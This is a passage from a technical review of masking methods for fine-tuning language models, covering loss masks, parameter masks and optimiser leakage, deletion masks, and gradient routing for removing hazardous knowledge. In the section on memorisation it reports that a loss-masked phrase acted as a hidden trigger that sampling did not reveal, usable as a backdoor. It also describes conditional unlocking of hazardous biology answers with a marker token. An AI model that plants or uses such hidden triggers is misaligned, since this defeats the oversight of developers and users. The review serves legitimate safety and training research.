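The masked model kept most of the improvement in correct answers that ordinary training brought, but it seldom named anyone, writing "he" or "she" instead. The untrained model often copied the name from the question, so names were far less common after masked training than before it. A mask can't lower a probability by itself. A likely explanation is that training on each unmasked target lowers the probability of every alternative, including names, and with the names masked, no target raises their probability again. This is a side effect if the developer wanted the model to keep using names from the question.

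### When masked text misleads

Learning through context harms the model when the masked text is wrong and the words after it don't fit it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured this by replacing about a tenth of the tokens in a training text. The replacements were random in one version, and in the other a small language model chose words that plausibly followed the preceding text. For "The doctor wrote a prescription for antibiotics", a random replacement for "prescription" might be "giraffe", and a plausible one might be "letter".

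Yuan and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large (774 million weights) from scratch on 9 billion tokens. Some runs used the wrong tokens only as prediction targets, some only as context, and some as both. They measured damage as the increase in the model's average loss on clean text. Plausible errors did more damage than random ones as context but less as targets. The smaller damage as targets is expected, since plausible errors require a smaller change in the model's predictions.

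Another experiment separately varied how well a replacement fitted the words before it and the words after it. Errors that fitted the preceding words better did more damage as context, but only when they didn't fit the words that followed. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore "giraffe" because it is obviously out of place, but cannot detect that "letter" is unreliable context for predicting "for antibiotics".

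Masking does not address this kind of damage. Yuan and colleagues masked the loss at exactly the positions of the plausible errors, which no real classifier could do. The mask recovered −13% of the damage in GPT-2-large and −0.3% in SmolLM2, another open model, so it left the models slightly worse or no better. They then kept every loss and instead changed the input at the same positions:

input representation = token's usual vector + s × r

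where s is a fixed strength and r is one of two learned vectors, one for reliable tokens and one for unreliable ones. This recovered 39% of the damage in GPT-2-large and 41% in SmolLM2. Placing the same markers at random positions recovered none of it in GPT-2-large. The mask had one disadvantage unrelated to context, which is that it removed about a tenth of all the training targets. A run that masked the same number of correct tokens would show how much this mattered.

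These models were learning language from scratch, with one token in ten wrong. A model in fine-tuning has already learned how words relate and trains on far less text, so a few misleading tokens should harm its general ability less. When Yuan and colleagues continued pretraining existing Qwen3 models, plausible errors were again less damaging as targets and more damaging as context, so the difference isn't limited to untrained networks. But they compared the mask and the marker only in models trained from scratch.

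A more local effect probably carries over to fine-tuning. If an agent makes a false claim and then acts on it, masking the claim still leaves the action as a training target. The model learns to take that action after reading such a claim, whoever wrote it. Masking could therefore stop the agent from making the claim but leave it just as likely to act on the same claim from a user or a web page.

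Markers can also work in fine-tuning. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before hazardous sentences about biology during continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on other biology and general-knowledge tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals alone lowered the two scores to 1.9% and 47.9%.

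Lee and colleagues did not compare marking with a loss mask, so it is unclear whether marking is better than masking in fine-tuning. Marking also has a serious drawback: it deliberately trains the model to produce the hazardous answers. The researchers intend it only for models that a company serves without releasing the weights.

### Memorising masked information

Fine-tuned models can reproduce personal details from their training data, and masking those details is an obvious precaution. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested this precaution in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, using the 125-million-weight version of GPT-2, a very small model. They fine-tuned it on emails from the company Enron after adding an invented signature, with an address and phone number, to 100 of them. They tested for memorisation by giving the model a sign-off and the person's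 name, drawing 100 samples and counting those that reproduced the signature word for word.

Without the mask, all 100 samples contained the signature, and 47 did when the prompt was just a space. With the mask, none did in either case. Kosireddy and Lucas didn't measure perplexity on other text or any other ability, so their results don't show whether the mask made the model worse in other ways.

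This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. In the printed sample email, the signature comes last, so the model could not have learned anything about it from later words. The word-for-word count would also miss a model that leaked only the phone number, and zero in 100 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Their other experiment put the masked text in the middle of the email. They inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each with a notice that the email had been modified. They masked the phrase but not the notice. When prompted with the phrase, the masked model produced the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the unmasked model. From a nearly empty prompt, the unmasked model wrote the phrase in 6% of samples and the masked model never did. The masked phrase therefore worked as a trigger that sampling did not reveal, which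 is equally useful to a developer who wants a secret watermark and an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor. Yuan and colleagues cite later work by the same pair in which the model's internal representations still encoded the identity of masked text.

Masked text can also prevent memorisation of the same information elsewhere. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models with loss on the reply only, using examples whose replies contained invented secret codes. In some runs the masked prompt also contained the code, and in others it said "[redacted]". They then hid the code from the prompt and ranked it against all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability the model gave each one. Their measure, called exposure, is

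exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to classify banking queries along with the codes. When the prompts showed the codes, median exposure stayed below 1.2, close to chance, even after each code had appeared 64 times. When the prompts redacted them, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances. The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy them from the prompt, and when the researchers put in a different code, GPT-OSS-20B copied the new one every time. Once a model can copy a code, its loss on that code is close to zero, so little gradient remains to make it memorise the code. If the code is redacted, the model can lower its loss on it only by memorising it. Redacting a secret from the prompt but leaving it in the reply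 therefore leads to more memorisation than leaving it in both.

Evidence on real records is more mixed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on private hospital records in which patients' and doctors' names appeared in the inputs but not in the training targets. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first character. Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after it, but the number of distinct names was 15 both times. Llama 3.1 8B's correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The original models had presumably never seen these records, so some correct completions must be guesses or names repeated from the surrounding text. The findings apply to loss masks only if training also excluded the inputs from the loss, as the description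 of the targets suggests.

### When to mask and when to remove

Applying a loss mask to a passage is enough when the only problem is that the model might write that passage, and when what follows is a good response to it. An insult followed by a calm reply meets both conditions, as does an agent's mistake followed by its correction. Deleting the insult or the mistake would remove the situation the model should learn to respond to.

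The developer should remove or replace any text that the model must not be able to use at all. In the test with invented authors, the masked model could answer questions such as "What is Roshni Rahman best known for?", although its training had never rewarded it for writing her name. If she were a real person, masking her name would not have kept those facts private. Replacing the name in both the prompt and the reply would remove the link between her name and the facts.

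Removal or rewriting is also better when later text relies on a false statement. If the developer can't rewrite both the statement and the text that relies on it, the dependent text needs a mask too. The rewriting variant of CGSI rewrites both in part, by having later turns follow a corrected passage. To find dependent text, the developer can cross out the masked passage in a few examples and see which remaining targets no longer make sense. If the passage is true and harmless to know, it can stay in the context with its loss masked, but if it is false or private, the targets that depend on it have to change as well.

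## Restricting which weights can change

A parameter mask freezes most of a model's weights during fine-tuning, whereas a loss mask leaves them all free to change. Developers freeze weights in the hope that the model will keep the old abilities that depend on them. How well this works depends on which weights are chosen and on the optimiser, which can change weights that the developer believes are frozen.

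### Building a parameter mask

1. Choose the pool of weights that the mask can select from, such as the last few layers or the added matrices of a LoRA.
2. Choose a budget, which is the share of the pool that training may change. Budgets of 5 or 10% are common.
3. Score every weight in the pool and rank them, or draw a random sample.
4. Build the mask, with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other.
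5. Apply the mask to the whole update at every training step.
6. Compare the weights before and after training. Every weight with a 0 should have exactly the value it started with.

The ranking in step 3 can cover the whole pool or each layer separately. A single ranking can concentrate the budget in a few parts of the model. In one LoRA experiment with a 10% budget, a gradient score selected 29% of the weights in one type of module and 4% in another.

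### How a frozen weight can still move

The obvious way to freeze a weight is to set its gradient to zero, which is enough under plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, whose update is roughly

new weight = old weight − η × (momentum / scale) − η × d × old weight

where η is the learning rate and d is the weight decay, a constant that pulls weights towards zero. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients, and the scale is a running estimate of their size. Setting the current gradient to zero makes neither of the last two terms zero.

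With the usual settings, momentum keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. Suppose a steady gradient has been moving a weight by η at each step, and the developer then masks it. Its next moves are about 0.9η, 0.81η, 0.73η and so on, which add up to about nine full steps. The problem arises when a mask starts partway through training or changes from batch to batch. If the mask is in place from the first step, the weight's momentum stays at zero.

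Decoupled weight decay needs no gradient at all. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies a masked weight by 1 − 0.000002. After 10,000 steps, the weight is down to

(1 − 0.000002)^10,000 ≈ 0.98

of its original value, a loss of about 2%. For a weight of 0.02 this is a change of 0.0004, as much as two full steps of training. (If the learning rate falls gradually to zero, as it often does, the loss is nearer 1%.) The shrinkage may do little harm, but it affects every nonzero weight that the mask was supposed to protect.

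One way to keep masked weights fixed is to mask the gradient, the optimiser's running averages and the weight decay together. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) does this in its final training. Another is to copy the original values back over the masked weights after each step. Freezing whole matrices is safer than masking single entries, because common libraries leave frozen matrices out of the optimiser's update.

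### Rules for selecting weights

The most common score is the average size of a weight's gradient,

score = mean of |∂ℓ/∂w|

over a small set of calibration examples. Training then updates the weights with the highest scores. The reasoning is that the loss responds most to these weights, so a small number of them should be enough to learn the task.

A second kind of rule looks for the weights that old abilities depend on and freezes them. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, score each weight by

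score = output sensitivity × |weight| × |input|

where the input is the signal that reaches the weight, and the output sensitivity measures how strongly the model's final output responds to the unit the weight feeds. A large weight with almost no input scores low, since changing it would hardly affect the output. Training updates only the lowest-scoring weights in each layer. (Methods for unlearning use related scores to find the weights behind a fault.)

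Developers can also train whole modules, such as only the B matrix in a LoRA, or choose weights at random, which requires no data or extra computation.

Choosing which weights to change based on the new task leads to different choices than choosing them to protect the old tasks. Suppose there are three weights, the budget allows only one to change, and the optimiser would move any of them by the same amount.

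| Weight | Gain on the new task | Harm to old tasks | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on the new task selects P, which does the most harm, while a rule based only on avoiding harm selects R, from which the model learns almost nothing. Q is the best choice if both goals count equally, but selecting it requires both scores.

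Chen and colleagues' method, DualSFT, scores weights for both goals by estimating how much changing each one would improve a loss that combines the new task with a KL penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on coding examples, allowing 5% of the weights to change, and compared this score with FISH Mask, an older rule based on squared gradients. DualSFT scored 44.5% on coding and 49.8% on four other tests, compared with 42.9% and 47.8% for FISH Mask and 28.7% and 50.9% for the original model. The comparison doesn't include a uniformly random mask, so it doesn't show how much either score improves on choosing weights at random.

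Both ideas are older than current language models. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) estimated each weight's importance to earlier tasks and penalised changes to the important ones. SNIP (2019) used gradients at initialisation to decide which connections to prune from a network. By 2021, researchers were fine-tuning sparse sets of weights in language models. In 2024, Xu and Zhang reported that randomly chosen sets could also work well, which raised the question of whether the scores were worth computing.

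### Random masks against gradient masks

LoRA creates a trap for anyone who tries to answer this question, because B starts at zero. Take a single entry of each matrix, with B = 0 and A = 3. Raising A to 4 leaves the product BA at 0, while raising B to 0.1 changes it to 0.3. At the start of training, then, the loss does not respond to A at all:

∂L/∂A = α Bᵀ (∂L/∂W) = 0

where α is a fixed scaling factor and W is the combined matrix. A gradient mask computed at this point can select weights only from B. A random mask over the whole LoRA also selects from A, so the two masks differ in their pools as well as in their selection rules, and a comparison between them can't say which difference mattered.

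Sun, Zhou and colleagues identified this flaw and ran the comparison without it in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a rank-16 LoRA on 500 examples each of coding, medical questions, legal questions, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. One mask selected the 10% of B with the largest gradients on 64 general instructions. The other selected a random 10%, so both trained 1,651,508 weights. Each mask stayed fixed throughout. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the first four tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence.

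The table gives the average rise in loss for this comparison and for two less careful ones. The levels varied between sessions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Comparison | Random mask | Gradient mask | Seeds in which random forgot less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random from A and B, gradient from B | 0.428 | 0.437 | 3 of 5 |
| Both from B, gradient mask nearly twice as large | 0.338 | 0.409 | 7 of 7 |
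| Both from B, same size | 0.294 | 0.449 | 7 of 7 |

In the matched comparison, the random mask caused less forgetting in every run, by 0.035 to 0.261. A rise of 0.294 means that the model gives a typical correct token about 25% less probability, and a rise of 0.449 means about 36% less. Medical questions accounted for four fifths of the gap. The random mask also did better on coding and mathematics, but there was no reliable difference on the legal task.

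The random mask also learned less. Just after training on a task, its loss on that task was higher than the gradient mask's in all 35 combinations of seed and task. This accounts for nearly half of the gap in forgetting, because a model that has learned less has less to forget. Averaged over the four earlier tasks, the gradient mask's loss was 0.074 lower than the random mask's just after training on each task and 0.081 higher at the end, which together make up the gap of 0.155. The higher final loss is the stronger evidence against the gradient mask, because it means the model ended up worse at the old tasks. The final loss was higher in six of seven seeds, but the difference is no longer statistically significant if any one of three particular seeds is left out.

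The experiment was inconclusive on accuracy. Sun and colleagues could score only the medical and legal questions, which have fixed options. The gradient mask retained 0.94 percentage points more accuracy on average than the random mask, with a 95% interval from 2.91 points worse to 4.80 points better. They had decided in advance to count the random mask as no worse if the interval excluded a disadvantage of 4 points, but it did not. They estimate that halving the interval's width would take about twenty seeds. In mathematics, every version ended with zero accuracy, partly because most answers hit the length limit before they finished.

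Several further checks supported the result on loss. A second computing environment gave nearly the same gap. Calibrating on examples from the five tasks themselves changed 42% of the selected weights but left the gradient mask's forgetting almost unchanged at the one seed tested. On Phi-2, a model from a different family, the random mask caused less forgetting in all four seeds, with an average rise in loss of 0.04, against 0.16 for the gradient mask. In an earlier Phi-2 comparison with unmatched pools, the gradient mask had appeared better, at 0.158 against 0.183. The two Phi-2 experiments also trained somewhat different sets of modules, so the pools may not explain the whole reversal.

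The learning rate and weight decay were the same as in the example above, but the decay is unlikely to have affected the outcome. Masked weights in B start at zero, so decay leaves them unchanged, and both masks kept all of A frozen.

Masking reduced forgetting only modestly. In the five-seed comparison, loss rose by 0.484 with the unmasked LoRA, compared with 0.437 and 0.428 with the two masked versions, and in one seed the unmasked LoRA forgot less than either of them. Reversing the task order had a much larger effect, cutting forgetting to about 0.11 with every mask, although Sun and colleagues tried this with only one seed.

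For a fixed mask on a standard LoRA, these results give no reason to compute gradient scores to protect against forgetting. The scoring pass takes 64 steps, about an eighth of the training on one task. The experiment doesn't show whether the random mask offers anything beyond weaker training. Stopping the gradient-masked run on each task as soon as its loss matched that of the random-masked run would help answer this.

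### Protecting the weights that old abilities use

A badly chosen score can do worse than chance, but other scores may still be useful. Hwang and colleagues tested their rule against random masks on NVILA-Lite-2B, a model that reads both images and text. To score the weights without the original training data, they had the model generate 64 prompts from random tokens and measured its responses to them. They then fine-tuned the model to recognise objects in drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and retested it on six benchmarks of abilities it already had. Fine-tuning without a mask lowered its average on those benchmarks from 62.3 to 13.8.

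| Share of weights trained | Old abilities, random | Old abilities, Model-Dowser | New task, random | New task, Model-Dowser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Informed selection kept more of the old abilities than a random mask at every budget and barely reduced performance on the new task. But its advantage was small at the 10% budget, where both methods worked best. It prevented 88% of the forgetting there, compared with 84% for the random mask. At 50%, the figures were 69% and 52%.

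We would expect this pattern if a fairly small group of weights matters most to the old abilities. A random 10% mask already leaves nine tenths of that group frozen by chance, so choosing weights by score can add little protection. A random 50% mask lets half of the group change, while a mask based on a good score still keeps all of it frozen. It therefore makes sense to try a small budget first, and to work on scoring when the new task needs a large one.

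Model-Dowser's success and the gradient mask's failure both suggest that fine-tuning should leave sensitive weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues' gradient mask trained the weights to which the loss on general instructions was most sensitive, and it did worse than a random choice of weights. Model-Dowser trains the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive, and it did better than a random choice. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that sensitivity explains the results, including the kind of model and the use of LoRA. A LoRA mask that selected the weights with the smallest gradients would be a direct test, but Sun and colleagues did not train with one.

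Hwang and colleagues used one learning rate for all these runs. Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting in some of the token-masking experiments, so an unmasked run at a lower rate would be a harder baseline to beat than 13.8.

### Updating a few rows of an added memory

Sparse memory fine-tuning adds new weights to a model and updates only a few of them at a time. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a memory to three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each memory is a table of 16,384 rows, and for each token the model retrieves only the few rows that best match the token's internal representation. The researchers first trained the memories on general chat responses, then froze all weights except those in the rows.

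The mask changes with every batch. The program counts how often the batch reads each row and compares this with how often general text reads it. One of the two scoring rules is

score = p log(p / q)

where p is the row's share of all reads in the batch and q is its share in general text. A row with 2% of the reads in a medical batch and 0.1% in general text scores 0.06. A row with 2% in both scores zero, however heavily the batch uses it. Training updates the 512 highest-scoring rows in each layer, about 3% of the table.

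Gupta and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 questions from medical exams. They measured forgetting by the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on trivia.

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

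The sparse memory caused almost no drift, but it gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as the other methods. A LoRA run stopped at the same gain might also have forgotten less. Perplexity may have improved because of the preliminary training on chat responses, since Gupta and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the sparse updates. They also did not test updating random rows, so it is unknown how much the scoring rule contributed. The second rule, applied to the same kind of memory, preserved both old abilities just as well but gained only 0.2 points on the medical questions.

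Adding the memory beside the existing layers was essential. When it replaced part of each layer instead, perplexity rose by about 26% and trivia accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, while the score on the medical questions rose by about one point. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, an earlier paper by Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), used the replacement design.

Goyal and colleagues set the gradients of unselected rows to zero just before the optimiser step and state that this leaves those rows unchanged. This would not be enough with AdamW, for the reasons given above. For example, momentum would keep changing a row that was selected in one batch but not in the next. Gupta and colleagues also mask the gradient and train with AdamW, so they may update more than 512 rows per step unless they mask the optimiser as well. Even a perfect mask of this kind only limits how many rows change in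 each step, so training could change every row in the table over more than 11,000 steps.

### Sparse changes without a mask

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged even when no restriction is imposed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning does not update every weight in practice, although it could. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 5 to 30% of weights change across a range of models and algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more weights, leaving only about 5 to 15% unchanged.

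A weight counts as "unchanged" here if it changes by less than a numerical tolerance, which matters because reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, the values nearest to 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, such a weight needs roughly 30 full steps in the same direction before it rounds to a different value. Some of the apparent sparsity may therefore be many changes too small for bfloat16 to record.

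The finding weakens one argument for parameter masks. If an unmasked run already changes only a tenth of the weights, a mask with a 10% budget doesn't necessarily make training more selective, and a count of changed weights is poor evidence that the mask restricted training. A small count also doesn't guarantee that old abilities survive, as experiments with an even sparser kind of change show.

### Masks that delete weights

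Some methods use the word "mask" for a different operation. Suppose three weights have the values 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7, and the mask is 1, 0, 1. A mask on updates keeps the second weight at −0.2 and lets training change the other two. A deleting mask sets the second weight to 0 and keeps the other two as they are. Training then consists of learning which weights to delete. (Developers also delete weights to remove a behaviour that they have confined to a reserved part of the model, but in that case they choose the weights before training.)

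*Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fully fine-tuned model. Each weight in a block of four layers gets a trainable score, and the model runs without the lowest-scoring 10% of weights in that block. Training adjusts only the scores, using the original fine-tuning data. With Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy from 46.8 to 47.3% on school mathematics, from 29.4 to 31.8% on coding, and from 41.2 to 44.1% on following instructions. Deleting random weights lowered the three scores to 38.4, 28.0 and 39.4%, so the choice of which weights to delete matters a great deal. The researchers picked a different block for each skill after trial runs on part of the data, which may have inflated the gains if the trials used the same tests.

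Deletion Tuning, from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, starts from a model that has not yet learned the task. During training, each weight W in one matrix per layer becomes

W × sigmoid(αG)

where G is a trainable number and α rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If G is 0.001, the multiplier is 0.73 at first and almost exactly 1 by the end. If G is −0.001, it goes from 0.27 to almost 0. The gradual change gives training a gradient to follow, although the final decision for each weight is simply to keep it or delete it.

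Lu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics, and the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all weights in every run. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The smallest Llama model reached 54.4%, six points short of full fine-tuning. Across three sizes of Llama, accuracy on six tests of earlier abilities stayed within one point of the original model's. Full fine-tuning lowered this accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and LoRA and random sparse training lowered it by up to 5.4 points.

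One version of the random sparse training updated 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning deleted. Lu and colleagues conclude that the small number of changed weights does not explain why Deletion Tuning caused so little forgetting, and that deletion itself does. The first conclusion is well supported, but the role of deletion is less certain because the two methods also differed in how they chose the weights and how much each weight could change. Deletion Tuning learned which weights to delete, and deleting a weight can change it by no more than its own size. The random version trained a fixed set of weights with a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate for full fine-tuning, so those weights could change a lot. Applying ordinary training updates to the weights that Deletion Tuning selected, with a limit on the size of each change, would separate the effect of deletion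 from the effect of which weights were chosen.

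## Confining unwanted learning to removable weights

A fixed parameter mask is the same for every training example, so bad examples update the same weights as good ones. Gradient routing makes the mask depend on the example. The developer reserves a small set of weights and flags the examples that may teach something unwanted. Flagged examples update only the reserved weights, which the developer removes after training.

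Gradient routing is meant for flags that miss some bad examples. If the flags were perfect, developers would have little reason to use it, because they could discard the flagged examples. The hope is that the missed examples will also train mostly the reserved weights, so that ablation also removes what the model learned from them. Experiments in pretraining support this fairly well, but the evidence from fine-tuning is newer and harder to interpret.

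### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. They apply the mask to the output of a layer:

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where a is the layer's ordinary output, m is a list of 0s and 1s for the current example, and stop() keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The output equals a whatever m is, so the mask doesn't alter the model's predictions, only what it learns from them.

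The method removes an ability in three steps. The developer first adds units to some of the model's layers. During training, flagged tokens update the new units but have little or no effect on the original units in those layers. Finally, the developer deletes the new units and briefly fine-tunes the model on good data to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They treated the stories that mentioned forests or trees, a fifth of the data, as unwanted. When they flagged every such story, discarding the flagged stories worked best against retraining on 64 forest stories. When they flagged only some, routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than discarding did, both before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data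 they routed.

They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those units at first raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After 32 steps of repair on web text and a short retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on biology text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement hardly changed the biology figure (0.17), so the units had evidently learned more than those tokens.

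### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this tendency absorption. Training on flagged examples builds features in the reserved weights, and those features are also active on similar unflagged examples. The model therefore already predicts the unflagged examples fairly well, which leaves little error to update its other weights.

A model with one general weight g and one reserved weight r illustrates this. The probability of an unwanted behaviour is sigmoid(g + r), and both weights start at 0. Suppose flagged examples have raised r to 3, and so the probability to 0.95. A missed example now has a gradient of −0.05, so one step at a learning rate of 1 raises g to 0.05. After the developer ablates r, the probability is 0.51. If the developer had discarded the flagged examples instead, the missed example would have had a gradient of −0.5, raising g to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62.

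In this model, a missed example moves both weights equally, but not very far. In a real network, the reserved weights may also receive a larger share of the update. Suppose a unit's effect is the product uv of its incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight. If both weights are 1.7 in a trained reserved unit and 0.1 in an untrained general unit, the reserved unit's gradients are 17 times as large. Some later work uses "absorption" only for this second effect.

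Both effects require the reserved weights to be active while the model trains on unflagged examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design in which each kind of data has its own module and only one module per layer is active at a time. Ablating the module for forest stories removed the model's ability to handle them only when every forest story had been flagged. If any flags were missing, the other module learned about forests from the unflagged stories.

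### Three kinds of data in Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a stricter version of gradient routing. In every layer, SGTM reserves some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and some feed-forward units, which process each token separately. The developer sorts the training data into three groups.

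| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | All weights on | Gradients of general weights set to zero | Reserved |
| Uncertain | All weights on | Normal | Both |
| Confidently wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General |

The flagged data trains the reserved weights, and the data confidently labeled as wanted teaches the model to work without them, so ablating them later does less damage. Unwanted examples that were not flagged fall into the uncertain group, so the reserved weights have to absorb the unwanted learning from that group.

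SGTM masks the gradients of the weights rather than those of a layer's output. Masking at the output would also change what earlier layers learn, and flagged examples would still update the layer's output matrices. As with other parameter masks, AdamW's momentum can still move a general weight on a flagged batch, but that momentum comes from data the weight was allowed to learn from, not from the flagged examples.

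Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM only in pretraining, where the model starts with no knowledge of the unwanted subject. In fine-tuning, the general weights may already store some of that knowledge, and routing new examples to reserved weights does not move it.

The first test of SGTM used children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. The model had 64 million weights, and each layer reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish. When the flags missed 1% of the Spanish data, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and noticeably better than a filter that missed the same 1%. The SGTM model's English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

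Shilov and colleagues measured how much the general weights learned from missed examples by working out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the ablated model's Spanish loss. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unflagged, and the ablated model did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, which they call leakage, is about 0.7%. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. These figures may be too favourable, because ablation can make a model assign absurdly low probabilities to some tokens. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage calculation, so some of the ablated model's Spanish loss could come from this damage rather than from a lack of learning.

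Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by comparing the size of the gradients from each language with no masks applied. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, as expected. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size.

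### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second test used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and flagged the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier put under biology, which held 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which these flags missed. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter).

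The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means ordinary training would reach the same loss with 5% less compute. A high penalty is good on biology text but bad on other text. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to an ordinary model's biology loss.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Tokens to relearn biology |
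|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge while keeping much more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. Its penalty on other subjects was small (Shilov and colleagues report it as 5% in some places and 6% in others). The filters have negative penalties because the compute saved by filtering went to training on more text about other subjects. At the same loss on other subjects, SGTM still had the highest loss on biology.

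RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text, lost its effect after only 13 million tokens. SGTM took 92 million, about seven times as many, which is strong evidence that it does more than suppress biology. The strict filter also took 92 million, so this result isn't evidence that SGTM resists relearning better than filtering. Shilov and colleagues also compared SGTM with less-trained versions of the filtered models, chosen to match it on general subjects. In that comparison, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, before the two converged, so part of the removal was probably shallow.

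The full model, before ablation, was also poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. With these settings, the reserved weights never learned the subject very well. This matters if trusted users are meant to have the complete model, but not if the developer only wants to remove biology. A looser version that let biology text update more of the shared weights had a biology penalty of 30% before ablation and 88% after.

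### Larger models and missing labels

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights, again in pretraining. Its method, GRAM, adds one module per restricted subject to each layer. The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Unlike SGTM, GRAM lets half of the restricted batches update the shared weights too, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the separation less strict.

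With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as training a separate filtered model for each set of subjects. So did a simpler method, which trains the main model without the restricted data, freezes it and adds a LoRA for each subject. When Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels, GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than either alternative. After ablation, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model is after 60% of its training. Filtering and LoRA left models as good as an ordinary one after 85% of its training, because both methods treated the unlabelled examples as safe.

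That is a clear improvement, although a model with 60% of the training still has a good deal of knowledge about the subject. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but did not test this explanation directly. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning would preserve the separation.

### Fine-tuning with an imperfect monitor

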